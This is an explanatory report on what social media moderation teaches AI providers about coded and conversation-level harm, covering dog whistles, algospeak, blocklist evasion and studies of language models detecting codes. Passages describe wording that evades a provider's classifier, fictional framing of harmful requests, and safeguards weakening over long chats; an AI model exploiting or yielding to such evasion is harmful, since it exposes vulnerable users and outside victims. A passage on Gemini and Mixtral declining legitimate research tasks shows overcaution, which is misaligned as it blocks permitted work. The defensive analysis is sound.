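# What Social Media Moderation Teaches About Coded and Conversation-Level Harm in AI Assistants

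## How platforms moderate, and how a conversation with an assistant differs

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks an online service's rules. On platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Roblox, where people post or message one another, trust and safety teams do this work and also write the rules. In the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Sullivan, who directs an industry body called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, traces the job back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s. It has since become a profession. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 practitioners worldwide, and Meta alone reports 40,000 people in safety and security.

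The companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude ("providers") now moderate private conversations between one person and a model. Some of the harm in those conversations can't be seen in any single message, a problem that platforms have struggled with for years. How much the platforms' experience helps providers depends on how moderation works in practice and on what changes when one party to the conversation is the company's own software.

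### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose someone comments under a stranger's photo, "I know which school your kids go to." *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes what usually happens next. It draws on two years of talks with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit.

Moderation starts with a platform's public standards, which ban threats and harassment in fairly general words. Many companies also keep longer internal guidelines, with definitions, exceptions and examples, so that different reviewers treat unclear cases alike. When a user posts something, software compares the text or image with databases of known banned material. This catches copies, especially of child abuse images. A newly written sentence matches nothing in the databases, so it goes up within seconds.

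The comment can then be flagged in two ways. A classifier, a model that scores content for the likelihood that it breaks a rule, may give it a high score, or someone who sees it may report it, picking the broken rule from a menu. Some platforms let the software remove posts with very high scores without human review, which is common for spam. Classifiers already find most of the content that some large services remove. Ofcom cites YouTube's figure that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos the platform removed in early 2023. The share depends heavily on the kind of harm. On Xbox in late 2022, it was 100% for phishing and piracy but 27.9% for adult sexual content.

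Most flagged items wait in a queue for review. Meta orders its queue by how likely items are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm would be. These criteria can conflict. Ofcom gives the example of one item that is probably vicious hate speech, with 100 viewers an hour, and another that is perhaps mildly harmful, with 10,000 viewers an hour and rising. People will keep seeing whichever item is reviewed second while it waits. The comment about the school would rank low in a queue that prioritises spread, since hardly anyone but the parent will read it.

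Eventually a human reviewer opens it. A typical reviewer handles hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each, according to Blackwell. The reviewer removes the comment, leaves it up, or escalates it to a specialist. After a removal, the platform may also penalize the author, for example with a temporary posting ban or an account suspension, and it may report illegal material to the police. The author can usually appeal, and moderators then review the decision. At Meta, a tiny fraction of disputes goes on to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta created and funds. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up.

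Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule. If 100 of 100,000 comments are threats, the base rate is 0.1%. A classifier that flags 90 of those threats has a recall of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless comments, or 999, reviewers receive 1,089 comments to find 90 threats, and precision is about 8%. If 10% of comments were threats, the same error rates would give a precision of about 91%.

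The team can demand a higher score before the classifier flags anything. It might then catch 50 threats and wrongly flag 50 harmless comments. Precision rises to 50%, but half the threats go through. Any setting trades missed threats against false flags, and on a large platform even good settings produce many errors. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in late 2021; if 1% of those went wrong, that would be a million mistakes daily. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, concludes that moderation at this scale always involves error and that enforcement is always probabilistic. Assistant providers face a harder version of this problem, because people planning an attack almost certainly make up far less than one in a thousand of the hundreds of millions who talk to an assistant.

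### Why the post became the unit

Platforms judge posts one at a time largely for practical reasons. A single post is easy to count, assign to any free reviewer, and remove. Platforms can also check it quickly as it is posted, before many people have seen it. Practitioners call this "guarding all writes", a phrase from Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team. Judging single posts also helps with consistency, because two reviewers applying the same rule to the same sentence have a fair chance of agreeing, but would probably weigh a month of messages differently.

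That last advantage has a drawback. The 33 moderation professionals in Blackwell's workshops wanted decisions to be both consistent and sensitive to context, and Blackwell concludes that companies repeatedly fail to deliver either at scale. Convenience and legal habit both encouraged platforms to judge individual posts by category. As Douek tells the history, the governance of online speech began under the influence of the American First Amendment tradition, which settles conflicts over speech in this way. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors cannot govern such a system, and that regulators should examine the design decisions made before any individual case arises.

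Platforms learned to look beyond the words of a post. According to Forum AI, a misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's text and instead track how fast, and in what pattern, accounts were resharing it. But platforms were still deciding whether a given post stayed up.

Moderation that judges each post on its own misses four kinds of harm. The first is coded harm, which uses words, numbers, emojis or images that have a second meaning for insiders. Examples include dog whistles, which carry hateful messages that outsiders don't notice, and algospeak, the substitute spellings people use to avoid triggering automated moderation. The second is a message that is abusive only in the context of its thread, such as a reply of "nice sweater" to someone whose classmates have mocked her clothes all week. The third builds up slowly, as when an adult grooms a child over weeks of messages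 that each look friendly. The fourth is spread over many accounts, as in brigading, where each participant posts something mild but the target receives hundreds of these posts.

The sweater remark comes from Ravi Iyer, a former Meta data scientist, in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues. Iyer's team counted reports of bullying and views of content that Meta later removed as hate speech. The team could get these numbers fairly low, partly because Meta had defined what counted, but people kept complaining of harm that the definitions missed. Iyer now prefers to ask users directly whether anyone has bullied them. That measure has errors too, but it can at least capture harm like the sweater remark.

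### What changes when the other party is a model

On paper, an AI provider enforces its rules through much the same steps as a social media platform. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists and software that matches known material. Trained reviewers then read a flagged exchange together with the conversation around it, and the company can ban the user, consider an appeal or, where violence seems imminent, refer the case to the police. The company also acknowledges that messages which seem harmless one by one can form a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. But conversations with an assistant differ from posts in at least six respects.

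Platform users write to each other, but an assistant's user writes to a model, so the network of accounts that moderators used to watch mostly disappears. Forum AI notes that providers can't measure how fast content is reshared and have little coordination to detect, although OpenAI and Anthropic do look for patterns across accounts. Providers therefore have to rely far more on the text itself. Platforms had found that users could easily disguise their text and that keeping up was expensive.

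Hinduja (2026) observes in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* that child safety policy has focused for thirty years on who is talking to the child. With a general-purpose assistant, no one else is in the conversation, and the person at risk is often the user. In a national survey by Hinduja and a colleague, nearly half of teenage chatbot users reported at least one harmful experience. These ranged from misinformation to encouragement of self-harm, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the harm is serious. The victim can also be someone outside the conversation. *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, from the child-safety body Tech Coalition, describes someone who uses a text tool to write sextortion messages, which threaten to expose a person's intimate images. The messages are persuasive but not explicit, so they may not trigger a filter, and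 the victim receives them on a different service.

On a platform, the target of a harmful post or a bystander can report it. A conversation with an assistant has no bystanders. A user who is planning to hurt somebody has no reason to report it, and a user whom the conversation is harming may not recognise the harm. The lack of reports matters less for harms that classifiers detect well, and some platforms already trust their classifiers more than user reports. It matters more for harassment and other harms that depend on context, where Ofcom says classifiers are weakest. On the other hand, assistants have no obvious equivalent of mass reporting, in which many accounts file false complaints to get a target removed.

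A platform hosts what other people write, whereas an AI provider's own model writes every second turn of a conversation and can introduce harmful content itself. The research project *How Safe Is AI?* found content that broke the rules on both sides of conversations, and found that the model produced profanity about twice as often as users did. Profanity is a mild offence, but the finding shows that a filter applied only to users' messages would miss many of the problems.

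The law may treat that half of the text differently too. Under a statute known as Section 230, American platforms are generally not liable for what users post. Most legal experts expect no such protection for model output, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). It is still an open question whether the output counts as protected speech. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, the court said only that it was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, and the case settled before the question was resolved (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Forum AI overstates this when it reports a ruling that the output was a product and not speech.

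A platform usually acts on a post after it is up, whereas an assistant can respond during the conversation. It can ask what the user means, decline part of a request, or give the number of a crisis line before any reviewer has opened the case. Platforms have simpler versions of this. Ofcom describes some that ask users to reconsider before posting something that looks problematic, or that show links to support organisations next to posts about suicide. Unlike an assistant, these notices can't respond to the user's answer. The assistant's advantage depends on the model keeping its judgment over a long exchange and noticing drift in a conversation it is part of. Hinduja points to Adam Raine, a teenager who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations reportedly began with homework and moved into confidences, and safeguards that held early in a session gave way later.

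People are likely to expect more privacy when typing to an assistant than when posting to an audience. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) argues that a chatbot conversation is closer to private messaging than to publishing, since only the user and the provider normally see it. Canada's proposed Online Harms Act exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material, imposed no duty to search for harmful content. Geist sees no good reason to give prompts less protection than emails or search queries. The analogy is imperfect, because an email company carries a message to someone else, whereas an assistant's model has to process every word to answer. Still, accepting that software will process a conversation does not mean agreeing to let an employee read it.

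### The dispute over the comparison

Many people who built moderation on social media think AI companies are relearning what their field already knows. At a professional conference covered by Magid (2026) in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI*, Del Harvey, who set up Twitter's trust and safety organisation, called AI safety the next stage of the same discipline. Vykhrest (2025), who used to work on safety at TikTok, lists lessons that took platforms two decades to learn in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. They include building safety in before launch and putting specialists in child development or mental health on the team. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Gahntz (2023) was already arguing in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here* that nobody needed to start from zero.

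The best evidence for this view comes from companies that did start from zero. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that two providers of AI companions, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. Neither they nor a third provider, Chai, directed users to help when a prompt revealed self-harm. Larger companies have such teams, but in late 2025 their published rules were still short. Carozza and Nossel, both members of the Oversight Board, counted just over three pages for Meta's AI against roughly 80 for its social platforms. Short rules leave reviewers, and users who want to appeal, with little to check a decision against, though they do not prove bad practice, since much of an assistant's behaviour comes from training.

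Board members also have a stake in the answer, because the Board would like a role in AI. As of July 2026, no AI company had publicly shown any interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The members' more careful claim holds up even allowing for that stake. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) grant that moderation differs from AI governance, but say the structure carries over: independent overseers, standards the company cannot rewrite at will, and published reasons.

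Critics of the comparison reply that in a conversation with an assistant, as Forum AI puts it, "There is no post to take down," and the useful question is what the model's next reply should contain. Rules about permitted content can also miss a conversation that is going badly wrong, because each message may comply on its own. Hinduja therefore wants the law to cover what a system does deep within a conversation and to require safety tests that run well past the opening exchanges. Geist objects on civil-liberties grounds. Platform rules deal with harm that reaches an audience, so a company that applied them where there is no audience would have to monitor exchanges that those rules deliberately left alone.

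This seems right about takedown rules, but it doesn't refute most of the veterans' case. Harvey and Vykhrest talk mainly about staffing, design, escalation and people who adapt to whatever a company blocks, none of which requires a public post. The veterans also don't defend the post-by-post method with much conviction. Iyer says that few trust and safety workers believe hiring more of them would solve the problem, and the Forum AI essay, whose author did this work at Meta, calls the debate over keeping posts up or taking them down the wrong one. The two camps want some of the same things from companies, including fuller disclosure of their safety rules and how they enforce them.

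For the four hidden harms, an assistant's provider has the whole conversation in order, which a platform reviewer with seconds per post seldom had. But it lacks a human recipient, the person most likely to explain what a coded or sarcastic message meant.

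## How coded language works and changes under moderation

Coded language depends on some readers knowing things that others don't. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready define a dog whistle as an expression that carries two messages at once, one for outsiders and another, often "taboo, controversial, or inflammatory", for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition for a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, most of them American.

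One of their examples is "inner city". In a March 2014 interview, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", where he said generations of men did not think about working. Taken literally, he was talking about places and unemployment. But Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, said that "inner city" and "culture" were "simply code words for what he really means: 'black'", according to The Nation's *Rep. Barbara Lee Hits Back at Paul Ryan’s Dog-Whistle Politics*. Ryan replied that his comments "had nothing whatsoever to do with race" and that he had been inarticulate, according to Roll Call's *Paul Ryan Says His Inner City Comments Were Inarticulate* (2014). It isn't clear from the transcript whether he meant race, because he never mentioned it and plenty of people say "inner city" when they mean a place.

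The phrase does affect some listeners in the way Lee described. *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021) cites experiments from 2007 in which people rated a fictitious politician's welfare programme. The words "inner city families" drew more negative responses from participants who already had a negative attitude towards African Americans. The experiments do not show what Ryan meant by the phrase.

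In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes overt codes, which insiders knowingly decode, from covert effects, which influence listeners without their noticing. If the phrase "inner city" works covertly, a moderator may not find anyone who could confirm its hidden meaning, because the people it influences don't know it has one.

Breitholtz and Cooper use a small scoring model to show what a speaker gains from a dog whistle's double meaning. The speaker addresses one outsider and one insider, and earns 1 point for each listener who receives the intended message. If the outsider also picks up the hidden message, the speaker loses a point. When both listeners receive their intended messages and the outsider misses the hidden one, the average is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. When the outsider hears both messages, that listener contributes (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and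 the overall score falls to (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. So a dog whistle can still benefit the speaker even if an outsider notices it. Breitholtz and Cooper call the scoring very simplistic, since the consequences of discovery can range from mild embarrassment to the end of a career.

### Hiding from people and hiding from software

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes algospeak as language intended to exclude machines rather than humans. For example, someone who posts a video about sex under a misspelled title wants everybody to understand the title and the filter to miss it.

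Each further substitution makes detection less likely but also loses some readers, which limits how far a writer can go. Fillies and colleagues formalise this tradeoff by having the writer choose the amount of distortion that maximises U × (1 − D), where U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the chance that a detector flags it. With invented numbers, a plain sentence that 95% of readers understand and a detector flags 90% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.1. A moderately altered version that 80% understand and the detector flags 30% of the time scores 0.56, and a heavily altered one with 20% and 5% scores 0.19. The best amount of distortion depends on what the readers share, so a writer can go much further in a community that has used the same substitutes for years than in a group of strangers.

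Strangers also have to understand the euphemisms used in illegal trade. A dealer who advertises drugs under an innocent name needs buyers to recognise it, but wants moderation software and the police to miss it. The advertisement usually also needs a price, a quantity or a way to get in touch, and those are harder to disguise.

These differences affect what a detector should look for. Software that reads about as well as an ordinary user should be able to decode much algospeak, since its writers want ordinary users to understand it. With a trade euphemism, the price and contact details may be better clues than the word itself. A dog whistle may offer no such clue, because it can be a correctly spelled word in a normal sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that its meaning can't be determined from its form alone. A reader also has to consider the speaker, the audience and the setting.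 Even then there may be no right answer. Baden (2023) argues in *Evasive offenses* that many evasive uses of language have no single valid classification, so more data and better technology would bring only limited gains.

### From coinage to replacement

According to Breitholtz and Cooper, a dog whistle has a life cycle. The expression starts without a hidden message, then carries one for part of the audience, and finally becomes so closely associated with that message that the speaker can no longer deny meaning it. They compare this to a neutral word becoming a slur. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes the rise and decline as a trade-off between the benefit a speaker expects and the deniability that remains. As more people learn a code, it reaches a larger audience but protects the speaker less, until everyone knows it and it offers no protection.

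The name "Willie Horton" went through this cycle quickly. Horton, a Black prisoner serving a sentence for murder, committed rape while on furlough, and a television advertisement supporting George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign featured him. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that in 1988 mainly very conservative speakers used the name in Congress. The average speaker who used it soon became much more liberal, presumably because people were now citing the advertisement as an example of racism. The analysis gives only a rough picture because it counted every use of a phrase, coded or literal.

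After people notice a code, a platform may add it to a blocklist, and users then look for a replacement. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Daniel Klug, who studies algospeak, describes how TikTok soon learns to recognise a spelling such as "B00BS" and people move on to new codes, images or even gestures.

In a live chat, users can find a replacement for a blocked word within a few messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which the filter turned part of a player's insult into hash marks. The player then sent a one-letter abbreviation, which others could interpret from the earlier messages. The hash marks may even have helped them interpret it, since they showed that a forbidden word had been there.

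### What blocking did on Instagram, and a code on Twitter

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the most common hashtags of the pro-eating-disorder community, whose members treat anorexia or bulimia as an acceptable way to live. Users could still post those tags, and other tags stayed searchable but came with a warning and links to help. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, and Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises their results. People largely stopped using the banned tags, but users created hundreds of variants of the 17 moderated terms, an average of 40 each. "Thighgap" alone had 107, including "thygap". The variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than the original tags, and posts carrying them mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the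 wider community of people with eating disorders.

These numbers don't fully support the university's headline that banning words "makes it worse". The most committed members were probably the most likely to learn the new spellings, and a group reduced to those members would give more likes and write darker posts even if the ban had made nobody worse. The researchers suggest another explanation for the extra engagement, that a search now brought up dozens of similar uncensored tags and so more material to look at. Both explanations may be partly right. The firmer finding is that blocking 17 terms left Instagram with hundreds to deal with. Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable but showing links to support organisations, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box.

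The spellings also acquired a social use. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from this community and found that variant spellings grew more frequent over time. It treats such spellings as a way for a community to build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Spellings that began as a way around a search block had become a sign of membership, which brings them closer to a dog whistle.

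The best-known case on Twitter began without a block on particular words. In September 2016, white supremacists on the message board 4chan started "Operation Google", which replaced slurs with the names of companies and products. "Google" stood for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. They wanted to get around Twitter's abuse rules and automatic detectors such as Google's Conversation AI. Ordinary brand names suited this purpose because a platform could hardly ban them.

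Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected over a million tweets containing the code words from a period of about a month and kept roughly a quarter of a million unique English ones. They labelled 1,999 by hand, 1,048 as hateful and 951 as harmless, such as a tweet from someone whose family skypes them at dinner. A classifier trained on the surrounding words labelled 79% correctly, but it wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless tweets, about one in four. Slightly over half the tweets in this sample were hateful, whereas most people who wrote "Skype" on Twitter meant the calling service. If one tweet in a hundred had been hateful, then at the same error rates only about 3% of the flagged tweets would have been hateful.

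Magu and colleagues also looked for new terms among the accounts that used the code most, and found none. Their study covered a short period, but the contrast with Instagram suggests that blocking itself may cause some of the rapid turnover that moderators complain about, since users whose code still works have little reason to replace it.

### Recent codes that a word list can't hold

When platforms block terms, users still find substitutes, which now include images and sounds as well as words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that convey their message through pictures and sound, with or without text. Their meanings change with popular culture, so an image that meant nothing a few years ago can become a sign that insiders recognize but a filter that checks only captions would miss.

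*Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, by Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, examines the comments under a January 2025 TikTok video of Elon Musk's controversial gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration. The video drew 131,000 comments within days. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe gathered examples by hand and found numbers, emojis and historical references that carried neo-Nazi meanings. They give no counts, so we don't know how common the codes were. Some were well known, such as the number 88, for "Heil Hitler", which has appeared in guides to extremist symbols for years but has too many innocent uses for a platform to block it. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly. For them, the code seems to have been as much a way to welcome newcomers as a way to hide, and Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe worry that it helps to radicalise people.

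*Substitution* (Risius, 2024) describes antisemitic posts on X that are coded through their claims rather than through special words. An influencer repeated familiar conspiracy theories about Jews but changed the name of the group, writing, for example, that "the Chinese" control the American music industry. Some readers understood, and one asked whether to exchange "Chinese" for "Jewish". Others missed the point and objected that the singer in the accompanying photo was Korean. Their corrections probably helped spread the post, since recommendation systems favour posts that get many replies. A filter that looks for hostile statements about Jews would find no mention of them, and one that took the words literally would record the Chinese as the target. Risius gives examples but doesn't estimate how often this happens, though the posts he discusses had millions of views.

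Some researchers now use "algospeak" for much more than altered words. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) selected 13,780 posts that scored high for evasion from 721,236 Reddit discussions about climate. Their category includes euphemistic labels and misused scientific jargon. General readers could see through the labels, but only those with expertise could see through the jargon, and Agarwal and Falade put the resulting reduction in harm at 16.5%. They conclude that user education would help with the labels and that the jargon needs subject experts. It is unclear whether the Reddit users were trying to get past a filter. Someone who misuses a technical term may not understand it, and the wider definition of algospeak can count that mistake as deliberate evasion.

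### Substitutes without bad intent

Many people who use substitutes are not trying to hide anything harmful. In a 2024 interview with the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sex. Users change their wording in response, which Calhoun calls "linguistic self-censorship". She says that the platform's practices disproportionately affect already marginalised people. Klug likewise describes algospeak as a survival tool for such communities. Someone who teaches about sexual assault or grieves for a friend who died by suicide may expect the software to react to a word regardless of the post's purpose. Fear of moderation can also lead people to disguise ordinary political discussion.

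People also repeat code words to oppose them. In one tweet that Magu and colleagues labelled, someone told a racist user that the account would not last and that everyone now knew what the company names meant. The researchers counted the tweet as harmless, but because it contained four of the code words, software that only searched for those terms would have ranked it among the worst.

A substitute spelling is therefore decent evidence that the writer expected a filter, but weak evidence of what the writer wanted to say. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who promote self-harm use an altered spelling of "suicide", and that 40% of everyone else who discusses the subject does too. The spelling then doubles the odds that the writer is promoting self-harm. If promoters make up 1% of the people discussing the subject, the probability rises to about 2%. The result would be similar wherever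 innocent use is common. A code that almost nobody uses innocently would be much stronger evidence, at least until outsiders start using it.

### When the reader is an assistant

A private conversation with an assistant has no insiders for a dog whistle to reach or outsiders for it to mislead, though a user may still write one out of habit or to see how the model reacts. Text that the user plans to post elsewhere does have a human audience. A request for a campaign slogan, for example, could include a phrase whose second meaning the eventual readers will recognise but the model may not. Similarly, a user can't buy drugs from an assistant but can get its help writing an advertisement that uses trade euphemisms for them.

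Algospeak is less useful with an assistant than on a platform, where people read the message and software moderates it. An assistant's model has to understand a disguised request to answer it, and a model that understands the request can also refuse it. However, providers may run a separate classifier alongside the model, and some wording could evade the classifier while still making sense to the model.

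Fillies and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this gap, although they designed it for platforms. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered up to five words in each, using seven strategies, to produce 700 items. Seven language models then had to decide whether each sentence was misinformation and reconstruct the original words. With unfamiliar code words, correct reconstruction fell to half after about one substitution, but it took roughly two to four before a model missed half the misinformation. The models therefore usually lost the meaning of the sentences before they stopped flagging them, which is a problem for anyone who needs a model to act on a coded request. Simple misspellings hid very little, and most models still flagged the majority of those sentences when five words were altered.

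The results for other strategies were less clear. Some alterations disrupted detection but left reconstruction largely intact, so a model can sometimes understand text that a classifier misses. The sentences were synthetic, in English and on one subject, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current ones. Better models should decode more, which would make codes both more usable and easier to catch.

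The models in this test also received each sentence alone. In a conversation, a user and an assistant can develop shared meanings, much as the Roblox players did, so that a later message looks harmless on its own. The provider, however, has the earlier messages that established those meanings.

Indirect and fictional requests don't have the weakness of codes, because the model can understand every word. A user might ask how a character in a novel would carry out a poisoning, or present the same question as a safety concern. The user may be hiding their purpose, but the innocent explanation is often true, since novelists do write about poisonings. In this respect, these requests are more like "inner city" than "thygap". No list of terms would separate the novelist from the poisoner, because the two might write exactly the same thing in a single message.

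A provider that relied on blocked terms could also repeat Instagram's experience. Users learn at once from a refusal that a wording has failed, as Instagram users did from an empty search page. Users of an assistant can't see one another's attempts, so a replacement wording should spread more slowly unless people share it on a forum, which the provider may not monitor.

People will also bring habits from social media to AI assistants. A teenager who has learned on TikTok never to write "suicide" may avoid the word with an assistant too, perhaps for fear that it will end the conversation or alert someone. The model may then miss a person in danger because it doesn't recognise the substitute, or the provider's software may treat the substitute as evasion and flag someone who is asking for help.

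## Finding new codes and telling them from ordinary speech

Recognising codes without flagging ordinary speech involves three tasks. List matching searches text for codes already on a list. Disambiguation decides whether a listed phrase carries its hidden meaning in a particular sentence. Discovery looks for codes that aren't on any list.

Some antisemites use the word "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish". List matching returns every post that contains the word, including cocktail recipes. Disambiguation should remove the recipes and keep the posts that use the word in its coded sense, such as conspiracy theories. When the same writers switch to another word, discovery has to identify it.

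### Matching a list

List matching searches text for the spellings on a list of codes. It is fast and takes little computing power, but it returns innocent uses along with coded ones and misses any code that isn't on the list.

Compiling the list of codes takes most of the work. Mendelsohn and colleagues drew their 340-entry glossary from academic papers, press reports, blogs and community wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the kind of group that uses it and a real example in context. The glossary covers more than 1,000 forms, counting variants. They warn that many entries may be more common in their innocent sense. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", for example, can be antisemitic codes, but people mostly use them to talk about finance.

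The compilers also tested how a classifier scored coded terms. They took 237 hateful sentences with a blank where the target's name would go, and filled the blank with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective API, a Google tool that prominent platforms used for scoring the toxicity of comments. The sentences with dog whistles scored as less toxic than those with slurs or ordinary names, although the rest of the wording was just as hateful. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary names, perhaps because the software didn't recognise some of them as words for a group. The test shows how much a score could depend on one word, though the sentences were artificial and Google is now retiring the tool.

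A language model might supply the missing knowledge. In the same 2023 study, researchers used 12 different prompts to ask GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to explain 480 forms of the codes. A bare question produced the hidden meaning only 8.5% of the time. When the prompt defined "dog whistle" and asked what the term "secretly" meant, the figure rose to 54.3%. At least one prompt produced the right answer for 80.3% of the codes, so GPT-3 had learned more than a single question revealed. However, a moderator scanning ordinary posts has no hint that a word has a secret meaning.

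Across all the prompts, GPT-3 correctly explained 56.0% of formal codes, the kind politicians use, and 29.4% of informal ones, the kind found on internet forums. When the researchers asked it for examples, it produced 69.4% of the formal codes in the glossary but only 12.9% of the informal ones. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later models also had more trouble with recent and local codes.

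### Deciding what a phrase means in a sentence

In disambiguation, a model receives a listed phrase, its possible hidden meaning and a sentence containing the phrase, then decides whether the use is coded or literal. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tried this on a large scale in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*. They searched for the glossary's terms in comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums and in speeches to the US Congress since 1900, and found more than seven million matches.

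The models first took a harder test, without being told which phrase to look at. Each model read 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, and had to say whether a code was present, identify it and define it. Sixty-two crowd workers did the same task by choosing from lists of options. The workers judged correctly whether a code was present 66.8% of the time. GPT-4 did so 85.0% of the time, and Google's Gemini 86.7% with a few worked examples in the prompt. When the test asked for a definition, scores fell to 47.3% for the workers and 73.5% for Gemini. Models sometimes picked out a phrase that was provocative but not coded. The workers were members of the general public, so outscoring them does not show that a model matches a specialist.

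GPT-4 did better when the prompt named the phrase, explained its coded sense and supplied about ten sentences to compare. Kruk and colleagues had GPT-4 make each judgement several times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On a small hand-labelled set, this raised precision above 95% but lowered recall. They then applied the method to 100,000 of the Reddit and congressional matches. GPT-4 labelled 16,550 of them as coded, and these became the Silent Signals dataset.

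The method kept only about one match in six as a coded use, even though most of the text came from forums chosen for being controversial. The true share may be higher, because the method discarded doubtful cases. Still, a platform that removed every match would have taken down a lot of ordinary speech.

The researchers checked 400 of the surviving examples by hand and found that 85.3% were right. In about another 4%, the writer used the word as a code, but with a different meaning from the glossary's. "Terrorists", for instance, is listed as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Most of the remaining errors were statements that referred to a hidden meaning without endorsing it. For example, GPT-4 found a dog whistle in Representative Cynthia McKinney's 2001 statement to Congress that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam.

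Safety features also interfered with the task. Gemini's interface blocked some answers about sentences containing words such as "groomers", even after the researchers turned down its filters, and Mixtral, another model, sometimes declined the task. Kruk and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, and newer models have since replaced all four models in the study.

### Searching for codes that nobody has listed

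*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) introduced FETCH!, a test of how well systems find new codes, and EarShot, a system for finding them. A test can't include codes that nobody knows, so FETCH! treats some known codes as unknown. It takes the glossary terms that occur in a collection of posts, gives the system being tested a fifth of them as "seeds" and hides the rest. The system searches the posts and returns a list of suspected codes, and each hidden term on the list counts as a hit.

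Precision here is the share of suggestions that are hits, and recall is the share of hidden codes that the system finds. The researchers combined the two in a score called F0.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives precision more weight, because a person has to check every suggestion.

EarShot first converts each post into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that posts with similar meanings are close together. For every post that contains a seed, it then finds the nearest other post, on the assumption that people who share a prejudice tend to talk about the same things even when they use different codes. The system has two versions. DIRECT gives the neighbouring posts to a language model and asks it to list any dog whistles. PREDICT first uses a hate speech classifier or a language model to discard posts that seem harmless,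 then runs a keyword extractor on the rest.

The researchers tested both versions on three collections of posts. The easiest was about 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals, all containing a dog whistle. The next was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a Twitter alternative popular with the far right. The hardest was seven million tweets, one million of which contained a listed phrase. The table gives the best score for each version and for Word2Vec, an older technique that finds words used in similar contexts.

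| Collection | Word2Vec, F0.5 | PREDICT, precision / recall / F0.5 | DIRECT, precision / recall / F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.06 | 14.9% / 13.5% / 0.15 | 20.3% / 56.3% / 0.23 |
| Gab | 0.02 | 14.8% / 1.7% / 0.06 | 3.0% / 13.6% / 0.04 |
| Twitter | 0.02 | 10.0% / 1.5% / 0.05 | 0.9% / 60.3% / 0.01 |

On Reddit, DIRECT found more than half the hidden codes, and one in five of its suggestions was right. On Twitter it found slightly more of them, but a reviewer would have had to read over a hundred suggestions for each correct one. PREDICT produced far fewer suggestions to read but found only about two of the 140 codes. Twitter itself would be harder than this collection, because Sasse and colleagues deliberately included a million tweets containing listed phrases.

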